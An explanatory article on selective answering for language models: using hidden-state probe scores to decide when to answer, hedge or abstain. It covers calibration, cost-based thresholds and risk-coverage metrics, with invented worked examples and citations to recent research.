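# Selective answering with probe scores: choosing when a language model should answer, hedge, retrieve or abstain

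## What a probe score is and what can be decided with it

In selective answering, a question-answering system chooses for each question whether to give its answer or do something else. Large language models will answer almost any question, and their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones. The system therefore uses an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. It answers normally when the estimate is high. Otherwise, it can hedge, look something up, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or abstain, which means withholding the answer, whatever words the user sees.

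A developer can get such an estimate by asking the model how sure it is, or by generating several answers and checking whether they agree. Another way is to use a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that reads the model's internal activations as the model processes the question or writes its answer. The probe's output is the probe score, and a higher score means that the answer is more likely correct. Some publications instead report a risk score, where a higher score means that the answer is more likely wrong. The developer still has to choose when to read the score, how far to trust its numerical value, and what threshold to set.

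### Hidden states and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer revises this list using information from earlier tokens, and the model computes the next token from the final version. The last token of the prompt is a natural place to look because its hidden state can contain information from the whole question, and the model uses it to compute the first token of the answer. In the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, each question produces 29 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each at this token before the model generates anything.

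A linear probe usually takes one of these hidden states, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives this form. The list w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. The logistic sigmoid σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

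To train the probe, the developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves h for each question, and marks each of the model's answers right (1) or wrong (0). The developer then uses logistic regression to find the w and b whose scores best fit these marks. The language model does not need to change.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed this recipe on 444 programming tasks. A model with 4 billion parameters read each task, and Di Cicco saved one hidden state of 2,560 numbers at the last prompt token. The model then wrote its code, and unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as required) determined whether it passed. About 40% of first attempts passed. Di Cicco rescaled and compressed the saved numbers, fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the tasks, scored the other 20%, and repeated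 this over 50 random splits.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Di Cicco's probe averaged 0.881 on tasks outside its training data, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length predicts linearly, so length accounts for little of the result.

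Probes do not always outperform baselines that use only the visible text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write out logical conclusions and found that ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, matched or beat the hidden-state probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a narrow win for the probe, with an AUROC of about 0.81 against 0.77 to 0.78 for a text-only baseline. It is therefore worth testing a simple text-only baseline before deploying a probe.

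How the answers are marked matters as much as the method. Unit tests give clean marks, but open questions need a grader. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with a reference answer, because string matching misjudges paraphrases. Villuri and colleagues found that marking by keyword overlap created an artificial signal that the probe could detect, because such marks depend partly on how an answer looks. A small number of marked answers can be enough. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) got robust results on trivia with as few as 160, although the same probe performed close to chance on maths word problems.

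A high score also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to catch questions on which the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but not errors the model learned from bad training data or mistakes in logic.

### One pass instead of many samples

The main alternative to a probe score is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement in meaning among the answers as a sign of error. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use the capital of France as an example. A model that has learned the fact answers Paris every time, while one that has not may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. The drawback is the extra computation. Kossen and colleagues report that the method takes 5 to 10 generations per question, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a range of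 5 to 20.

A probe needs only the hidden states from a single forward pass, or one run of the text through the model's layers, which the model has to make anyway. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) count the extra work as one dot product. Bhatnagar and colleagues, who use small neural networks rather than linear probes, put the extra computation at under 0.1% of that needed for one token.

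Probes take less compute than sampling methods, but they are not necessarily better. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes performed worse than sampling. Bhatnagar and colleagues did beat semantic entropy, a sampling method, in all 12 of their pairings of model and dataset once the detector could read the answer. But they reported the best-performing layer in each setting, which favors a method that has layers to choose from. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that once several answers to the same question have been sampled, an early probe adds nothing measurable to what their agreement already gives. The reasons to use a probe are therefore speed and lower compute, and they apply only to people with access to the hidden states. People using a closed model without that access can still use sampling.

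### Before, during or after the answer

If the probe is read at the last token of the prompt, the system can still skip generation, send the question to another model, fetch documents first, or let the model reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes at this point to help route maths and coding problems. The drawback is that the score can reflect only the question and the model's processing of it, because no answer exists yet.

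Once the answer is complete, the system has better evidence of whether it is correct but fewer choices about what to do. It has already used the compute to generate the answer, but it can still deliver it, hedge it, check it, try again or withhold it. Alkiek and colleagues measured AUROC before and after the answer on a small model meant for laptops. It rose from 0.63 to 0.83 on clinical exam questions and from 0.81 to 0.92 on general reasoning puzzles. They had fine-tuned the model so that its hidden states would predict correctness, which added 0.12 to the after-answer figure on the clinical questions and at most 0.04 to any before-answer figure, so an unmodified model would show a smaller gap on the clinical questions. The direction of the gap is still solid, as Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the reading with the answer did better in all 12 of their pairings.

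A weaker early score can still be more useful than a stronger later one if it saves enough work. On a server with four sizes of the same model, Alkiek and colleagues' system used an early probe to skip sizes likely to fail. Without the probe, accuracy on the clinical questions fell by 6.3 points at similar speed. When they tuned the system for a single device, the tuning switched the early probe off on all three tasks, because the first, quick answer took little work to generate and check.

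Reading a probe score during generation lets a system stop a failing answer partway and switch to something else. If a chatbot displays text as it writes, however, the system cannot withhold words the user has already seen. Some probes score each token to flag invented names and dates.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector on complete answers to professional multiple-choice questions, then tested it on partial ones. Its AUROC was only 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%. Kirin's probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It scored 0.758 on logic puzzles, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Much of that may reflect question difficulty, since on a second set of questions those token probabilities plus simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But difficulty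 cannot explain the result on 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

### The decision rule and a running example

A system answers if the probe score is at least the threshold, and otherwise does something else. It can apply this rule more than once, with different thresholds. Alkiek and colleagues use one threshold for skipping an attempt, another for accepting an answer without a further attempt, and a third for deferring to a person.

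In an invented example, a developer scores 1,000 held-out questions and sorts them into five bands by score. These questions are labelled and are used neither to train the probe nor to report final results.

| Score band (invented data) | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 300 | 291 | 9 | 97% |
| 2 | 250 | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| 3 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% |
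| 4 | 150 | 45 | 105 | 30% |
| 5 (lowest) | 100 | 9 | 91 | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

AUROC can be calculated from the table. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer is in a higher band in 174,106 of these pairs, and both answers are in the same band in 22,888. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 185,550 / 210,000, or about 0.88.

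With the threshold at the bottom of band 2, the system answers 550 questions and gets 34 wrong, compared with 300 errors if it answered everything. It also withholds 184 correct answers. Lowering the threshold by one band releases 130 of those, along with 70 more errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions at every possible threshold.

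### Ranking and calibration

So far the example has used scores only to rank answers. Scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. If every question in a band got the same score, calibrated scores for the five bands would be 0.97, 0.90, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.09.

Suppose a second invented probe scores the same bands 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The order is identical, so AUROC is still 0.88. But if a developer sets the threshold at 0.9, expecting at least nine in ten answers to be right at every score at or above it, the model now also answers band 3, and the errors rise from 34 to 104. Conversely, a probe that scores every question 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on this data, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing between questions.

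The sigmoid guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but whether that number matches the real frequency of correct answers has to be measured. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left out the sigmoid and judged their raw score by AUROC alone, which is fair for a study of ranking but doesn't provide a probability to act on. The common measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. With each band as a group, the second invented probe has an error of 0.16. Researchers generally count values below 0.05 as good, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026).

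Real probes can also rank questions well but be poorly calibrated. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained a probe on maths problems in English and applied it to nine other languages. Its average AUROC was 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language, but its calibration error was 0.125, compared with 0.031. Part of the reason is probably that the model solved 72% of the problems in English and only 15% in Swahili, so a probe trained on English overestimates the model's chance of success. Rescaling the scores with a fitted curve, which preserves their order, reduced the error only to 0.099. Spreading the same amount of training data over ten languages reduced it to 0.043.

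Probes can be well calibrated, at least on familiar material. Those in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* had calibration errors of 0.014 to 0.024. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's own stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was less than half as large (0.044 versus 0.093). Forecasts the model stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time.

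A score can rank cases well even when its cut-off is badly placed. Villuri and colleagues give a clear example that doesn't involve a probe. They asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The margin by which it favoured yes over no was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887), but it was always above the cut-off for answering yes. Moving the cut-off, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%.

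That repair needed only an ordering and some labelled examples to set the threshold, not probabilities. A developer can likewise set a threshold for an uncalibrated probe by counting errors on held-out questions, as long as later questions resemble those. Calculating the threshold from how harmful errors and abstentions are, however, requires calibrated probabilities.

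## Deciding what errors and abstentions cost

To calculate a threshold, a developer has to put correct answers, errors and abstentions on one scale. The simplest way is to set the value of a correct answer to 1 and express the cost of an error, c, and the cost of an abstention, a, relative to it.

### The break-even probability

If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. Abstaining is worth −a. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

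p − (1 − p)c ≥ −a, which rearranges to p ≥ (c − a) / (1 + c).

With calibrated scores, the threshold for answering is the break-even probability, at which answering and abstaining have the same expected value. If a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs 3 and an abstention costs nothing, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75. If each abstention costs 0.5, perhaps because the user has to search elsewhere, the threshold falls to (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

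The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the same rule in terms of losses. The classifier should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 + c and an abstention loses 1 + a, so the system should answer when (1 − p)(1 + c) is at most 1 + a.

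In the running example, the five bands had 97%, 90%, 65%, 30% and 9% of answers correct. The table gives the total utility at each possible threshold when each error subtracts 3.

| Lowest band answered | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Utility, a = 0 | Utility, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 9 | 700 | 264 | −86 |
| 2 | 516 | 34 | 450 | 414 | 189 |
| 3 | 646 | 104 | 250 | 334 | 209 |
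| 4 | 691 | 209 | 100 | 64 | 14 |
| 5 | 700 | 300 | 0 | −200 | −200 |

If abstentions carry no penalty, the cut-off is 0.75, so the model answers only the top two bands and the utility is 516 − 3 × 34 = 414. If each abstention loses 0.5 points, the cut-off falls to 0.625 and the model also answers band 3. That band's 130 correct answers and 70 errors give 130 − 3 × 70 = −80 points, but abstaining on all 200 questions would give −100.

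The value of *a* depends on what the system does instead of answering. If it hands the question to a stronger model that often gets it right, abstaining may be a gain, which would make *a* negative. The value may also differ from question to question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) therefore pass a question on only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of the call.

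### Folding the costs into one number

Researchers often score selective systems with a formula that contains only one cost parameter. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use

utility = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N,

where C is the number of correct answers, E the number of wrong ones, N the number of questions, and τ a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being correct adds (1 − τ)p − τ(1 − p) to the numerator on average, which simplifies to p − τ. It therefore raises the score when p is above τ and lowers it when p is below τ, so τ is the break-even probability. An error costs τ/(1 − τ) times as much as a correct answer earns, so τ = 0.75 corresponds to c = 3. For the top two bands the formula gives (0.25 × 516 − 0.75 × 34)/1,000 = 0.1035, which is the 414 from the table multiplied by 0.25 and divided by 1,000.

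The formula has no term for abstentions, but it doesn't need one. With an abstention cost, total utility is C − cE − a(N − C − E), or

(1 + a)C − (c − a)E − aN.

The last term is the same at every threshold, so the best threshold depends only on the ratio (c − a)/(1 + a). This ratio is the number of correct answers the developer would give up to avoid one error. With c = 3, it is 3 when a = 0 and 1.67 when a = 0.5.

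The same utility equals coverage multiplied by the accuracy of the answers given minus τ. A system that always abstains scores zero, so a selective system with a negative score is worse than no system. Several of the systems below have negative scores.

Scores at different values of τ are hard to compare because a perfect system scores only 1 − τ per question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports results both on this scale and on one where a correct answer always scores 1. At τ = 0.9, one method led another by 0.006 on the first scale and 0.063 on the second.

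### Capping the risk or fixing the coverage

Some deployers can't measure errors and abstentions on one scale. For example, a wrong answer may harm a patient, while an abstention takes up a nurse's time. Franc and colleagues note that this kind of mismatch in physical units is a common obstacle to Chow's approach, and they describe two alternatives. A deployer can cap selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk.

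A risk cap suits a deployer who has promised a customer or regulator a certain error rate. Suppose the cap is 10%. The top two bands have a selective risk of 34/550, or 6.2%, and adding all of band 3 raises it to 104/750, or 13.9%, so the system can answer only part of band 3. If it answers 84 of band 3's 200 questions, chosen at random, the expected total is about 63 errors in 634 answers, or 10%.

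The cap applies to the average error rate, so the error rate among the last answers admitted can be well above 10%. Here it is 35%. In Franc and colleagues' derivation, too, the highest risk that the optimal rule accepts on an individual question is never below the cap and can be well above it. Answering band 3 breaks even if one error does as much harm as 130/70, or 1.86, correct answers do good. A deployer who thinks an error is worse than that should stop at band 2, even though the cap allows more.

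A coverage target suits a deployer whose fallback has limited capacity. If reviewers can handle 400 of every 1,000 questions, the system must answer the other 600. It answers all questions in the top two bands and a random quarter of those in band 3, for an expected selective risk of 8.6%. The danger is that the system will keep answering 60% of questions even when they become harder. A cut-off based on costs adjusts better because fewer answers clear it when a batch contains more hard questions, provided that the scores stay calibrated.

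Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers when the conditional risk, the chance of error on that question, is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. When the risk equals the threshold, the system may have to choose at random. Random choice matters in the example because 200 questions share one score, but it is rarely needed when a probe gives almost every question a different score.

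The proofs assume that the developer knows the true distribution of questions and correct answers, which nobody does in practice. Ranking only requires the score to order questions by their true risk, though no real probe does this perfectly. A threshold on an imperfect score is still the best rule that uses only that score, as long as a higher score always means a larger share of correct answers. The developer must also estimate the threshold from labelled examples, and there is no statistical guarantee that a cap that holds on those examples will hold on new questions.

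### Stating the cost in the test

Most benchmarks make abstention irrational because they award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or an abstention. In Chow's rule, this scoring means c = 0 and a = 0, so the break-even probability is zero and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The model in the running example scores 700 points if it answers everything and 516 if it answers only the top two bands, even though answering only those bands avoids 266 errors.

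Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models continue to make confident errors after training partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that adding a few separate hallucination tests won't change the incentive while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

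They propose writing a confidence target t into the instructions for each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A later version, which Moon uses, gives t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The break-even probability is t in both versions.

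Stating the target matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If a benchmark hides its penalty, the penalty's value can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. Putting the penalty in the instructions allows one model, in principle, to do best at every target, and lets graders choose somewhat arbitrary values of t without being unfair.

Deployers can't yet replace a probe threshold by stating the penalties in the prompt, because models mostly don't follow such instructions reliably. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. The break-even probability rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range, yet the models' abstention rates barely changed. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the prompt's wording affected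 abstention much more than the value of t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

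Training might close the gap. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any target in its prompt, without an outside system to compare a score with a threshold. It describes earlier failures, which other researchers have blamed on noisy optimisation and limited model capacity. Moon's own attempts gave mixed results. One model, trained on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 17% of questions at an unseen target of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter target of 0.5. Another model did better than always abstaining at an unseen target of 0.75, but only one training run was reported.

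Applying the rule outside the model is more dependable, because raising the threshold can then never increase coverage. But this doesn't make the answers worth giving. Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule to the stated confidence of ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Average utility over penalties of 10 and above rose for every model but stayed below zero. The models' stated confidence was far too high, so too many wrong answers still passed the threshold.

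### Turning a score into a probability

The usual repair for scores that are too high or too low is to fit a curve from the raw score to the observed share of correct answers. Logistic scaling, often called Platt scaling, uses

p = σ(αz + β),

where z is the probe's total before the sigmoid, and the developer fits α and β on labelled examples. The parameter β moves all the probabilities up or down, while α spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as α is positive, the order of the answers and the AUROC do not change.

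The second invented probe scored the five bands 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.75 on these raw scores, the system answers the top three bands, and its utility is 334 instead of 414. Rescaling with α = 1.16 and β = −1.85 changes the scores to 0.97, 0.90, 0.67, 0.30 and 0.09, so the system answers only the top two bands at the same threshold.

Terven and colleagues show how much scaling can matter with real answers. Their score came from asking a model whether its proposed answer was true rather than from a hidden-state probe, but the scaling works the same way. They fitted α and β on 500 trivia questions and tested the scaling on 2,000 others, averaging over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. With raw scores, the system answered 71% of questions, got 36% of those wrong, and did worse than always abstaining. With scaled scores, it answered 20%, got 23% of those wrong, and had a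 small positive utility. The AUROC was 0.779 in both cases.

Scaling a score can't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At τ = 0.85, the scaled score released only two of the 2,000 answers because it was almost never that high. A separately trained scorer with an AUROC of 0.852 released 21% at the same cut-off, and 11% of those were wrong.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can follow a curve of any shape, provided the curve never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and merges neighboring groups when the higher-scoring one has a smaller share of correct answers. Each merged group gets its combined share, and the merging repeats until the shares never fall as the score rises. This method can fit noise more easily than a two-parameter curve, and it gives all the answers on one step the same value.

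Moon applied isotonic regression to the same kind of scores as Terven and colleagues and, in an experiment on one model, also varied the number of labels. At t = 0.75, with a correct answer scored 1 and an error scored −3, raw scores gave a utility of −0.887 per question. Recalibrating on 100 labelled questions raised this to −0.042, on 200 to +0.023, and on 2,540 to +0.036. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred labels.

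Those labels have to come from questions like the ones the system will face. When Moon fitted the curve on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with lesser-known subjects, the system scored worse at t = 0.75 than if it had always abstained. The labels must also describe the answer the user will see. Yang and colleagues point out that if a developer marks a question as solvable when any of five attempts succeeds, a question with a 20% chance of success per attempt will be marked solvable 67% of the time.

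A developer can also skip the probabilities and choose the threshold with the highest measured utility. In the table for the running example, the utility with free abstentions peaks at band 2. This method is simpler for a system with one set of costs, and a badly fitted curve can't affect it.

Calibrated probabilities are more useful when the consequences of errors and abstentions differ between questions. The developer of a medical assistant might treat an error about a drug dose as 20 times worse than one about opening hours. If the probabilities are calibrated within each type of question, the developer can calculate a separate cut-off for each type.

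Both methods are subject to sampling error. With abstentions at 0.5, including band 3 gains only 20 points, because its 65% accuracy is just above the 62.5% cut-off. That accuracy is estimated from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so another sample could easily reverse the choice.

### When nobody knows the costs

Critics could object that c is a made-up number, and Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They say that a penalty reflecting real harm would depend on the problem, the application and the users, which makes it impractical for a general benchmark. A deployer knows more about the application but still can't measure c precisely.

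But choosing a threshold often doesn't require precision. When abstentions carry no penalty, a band is worth answering as long as c is below its ratio of correct answers to errors. For the running example, this gives the following ranges.

| Cost of an error, c | Break-even probability | Bands to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 0.09 | All |
| 0.10 to 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.30 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.43 to 1.86 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 1 to 3 |
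| 1.86 to 9 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 1 and 2 |
| 9 to 32 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 1 |
| Above 32 | Above 0.97 | None |

Two colleagues who put the cost of an error at 2 and at 8 would still choose the same threshold. The table can also be read in reverse, from a threshold to the error costs it implies. A team that answers every question without discussing costs is acting as if an error costs less than a tenth of what a correct answer is worth.

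Choosing the wrong row usually isn't disastrous either. If the developer assumes c = 3 and answers the top two bands, but c is actually 12, the utility is 108, compared with 183 for answering only band 1 and −2,900 for answering everything.

With finer scores, the best threshold moves whenever c does, so five wide bands make the choice look more stable than it usually is. Terven and colleagues measured their trained scorer at six cut-offs on 200 trivia questions. Coverage fell from 46% at τ = 0.60 to 34% at 0.75, 19% at 0.85 and 1% at 0.95. Coverage therefore falls by about a quarter as the cost of an error, c, rises from 1.5 to 3, and almost to zero when c reaches 19.

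A moderate mistake about c changes utility less than it changes coverage. Suppose the true cost is 5.7, which corresponds to τ = 0.85. At the coverage and error rates that Terven and colleagues report, the correct cut-off yields about 99 points per 1,000 questions, and the cut-off for c = 3 yields about 92. The cut-off for c = 1.5 gives a net loss of a little over 30 points, which is worse than abstaining on every question. These figures are based on few errors, but they suggest that an estimate of c within a factor of two is good enough.

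If the plausible values of c span more than one row of the table, the developer can ask about a specific trade, such as whether avoiding band 3's 70 errors is worth losing its 130 correct answers. People who can't estimate c may well be able to answer that.

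## Drawing and comparing risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows every possible trade-off between errors and withheld answers for a probe, so a developer can compare them before choosing a threshold. It also allows a fair comparison between probes, or between a probe and a model trained to abstain.

### From a scored list to a curve

To draw the curve, the developer sorts the held-out answers from highest to lowest score and releases them one at a time. Each release adds a point, with coverage (the share of questions answered) on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. In the running example, the ends of the five bands give these points.

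| Lowest band answered | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 55% | 34 | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 104 | 13.9% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 90% | 209 | 23.2% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 300 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

All the answers in a band have the same score, so the developer orders them randomly, and the risk changes gradually from one point to the next.

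At 100% coverage, selective risk equals the model's overall error rate, here 30%, regardless of how the probe ranks the answers. A probe that scores at random gives a flat line at 30%. With a perfect ranking, risk stays at zero up to 70% coverage, where the correct answers run out, and then climbs to 30%.

The left-hand end of the curve is the least reliable part because it is computed from few answers. At 5% coverage, the system in the example has released only 50 answers, so one more error raises the risk by two percentage points. Real curves often jump around there before they settle.

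A cap on risk is a horizontal line across the plot, and a coverage target is a vertical one. The break-even probability also determines a point on the curve, which is easiest to see by plotting the table's last column against coverage. The slope of that plot is the error rate among the answers being added, and the system should stop adding answers when the slope exceeds one minus the break-even probability.

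### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare many probes usually want a single number for each. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_k is the selective risk after the k highest-scoring answers and N is the number of questions. It is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. The running example has an AURC of 0.097, compared with 0.30 for random scores.

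Part of that 0.097 would remain even with a perfect ranking, because covering more questions adds errors once all the correct answers are included. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the area under the ideal curve to get the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking. For an error rate r, the ideal area is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). With r = 0.3 this is 0.050, which leaves an E-AURC of 0.047.

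E-AURC still depends partly on the model's accuracy, even though the subtraction was meant to leave only a measure of ranking. Suppose the model gets only 500 of the 1,000 questions right, while its right and wrong answers are each spread over the five bands in the same proportions as before. The AUROC is still 0.88, because it doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers there are, but E-AURC rises from 0.047 to 0.073. Comparing E-AURC between two models, or between an easy and a hard question set, therefore mixes the quality of the probe with the accuracy of the model.

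AURC also gives some errors far more weight than others. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC can be written as a reweighted error rate, and that the usual estimates converge on the true value as the test set grows. An error first released at coverage c adds to the risk at every coverage from c to 1, which gives it a weight of −ln c. The weight is 3.0 for an error released at 5% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. In the running example, band 1 contains 3% of the errors but accounts for 20% of the AURC.

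*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting is excessive. It replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of errors released by the number of all questions instead of the number answered. The last column of the table gives its values. The area under this second curve, called AUGRC, is 0.069 in the example, which means that 6.9% of all questions receive a wrong answer, averaged over all coverages. An error's weight is now 1 − c, which is 0.95 at 5% coverage and 0.5 at 50%. Band 1's errors now account for 11% of the total.

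AUGRC depends only on accuracy, A, and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A(1 − A) + (1 − A)² / 2.

The second term is the value for a perfect ranking, and the first is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. Better accuracy or a better AUROC always improves AUGRC, but AURC can get worse even when both improve. On a standard set of small images, Traub and colleagues found that one confidence score had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, yet a worse AURC. The difference came from a few of its 446 errors that were ranked near the top, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

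The labelling problem also matters for language models, because a grader that marks a correct, high-scoring answer as wrong distorts AURC more than any other grading mistake. But heavy weights near the top of the ranking suit a deployer who will answer only the safest fifth of questions, because no practical threshold will catch an error with a very high score. Both areas also average over coverages that nobody would use. If a product has to answer at least half of its questions, the left half of the curve is irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area in such cases.

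### Two probes with the same AUROC

AUROC does not reflect the model's accuracy. In the half-right example above, AUROC is unchanged, but the top two bands now cover 43% of questions with a risk of 13%, instead of 55% with a risk of 6%. AUROC also does not show where the errors fall in the ranking. For example, two hypothetical probes might score the same ten answers, three of which are wrong.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
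|---|---|---|
| Places of the three errors in the ranking | 1, 9, 10 | 5, 7, 8 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| AURC | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each probe puts a wrong answer above a right one in 7 of the 21 possible pairs, so their AUROCs are equal. Probe A ranks one wrong answer far too high but is otherwise perfect, while probe B makes several moderate ranking errors. A is the better choice at 80% coverage, although its AURC is nearly twice as high, and B is better at 40%. Their AUGRCs are equal, which is right on average but doesn't help a developer choose between them at either coverage.

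Measures can also rank scores differently on real answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, scored one model's answers to biomedical questions in two ways. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.811, against 0.791 for semantic entropy combined with a probe. A developer who chose by AUROC alone would have picked semantic entropy, but the combination had the better E-AURC, 0.114 against 0.132. These gaps are small for a test of 150 questions, and their direction could easily change in another sample.

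### Comparing systems at the same coverage

The simplest remedy is to compare risks at a fixed coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods designed to minimise risk at a target coverage, using 44 image and tabular datasets. No method was best overall, and most did not differ significantly. The best choice depended on what the user cared about, such as the error rate, keeping to the target coverage or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

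Matching coverage matters most when one of the systems has no threshold. Abstention training, for example, teaches a model to say "I don't know" by itself. The trained model has a fixed coverage, so it is a single point on the plot, while a probe with an adjustable threshold traces a curve.

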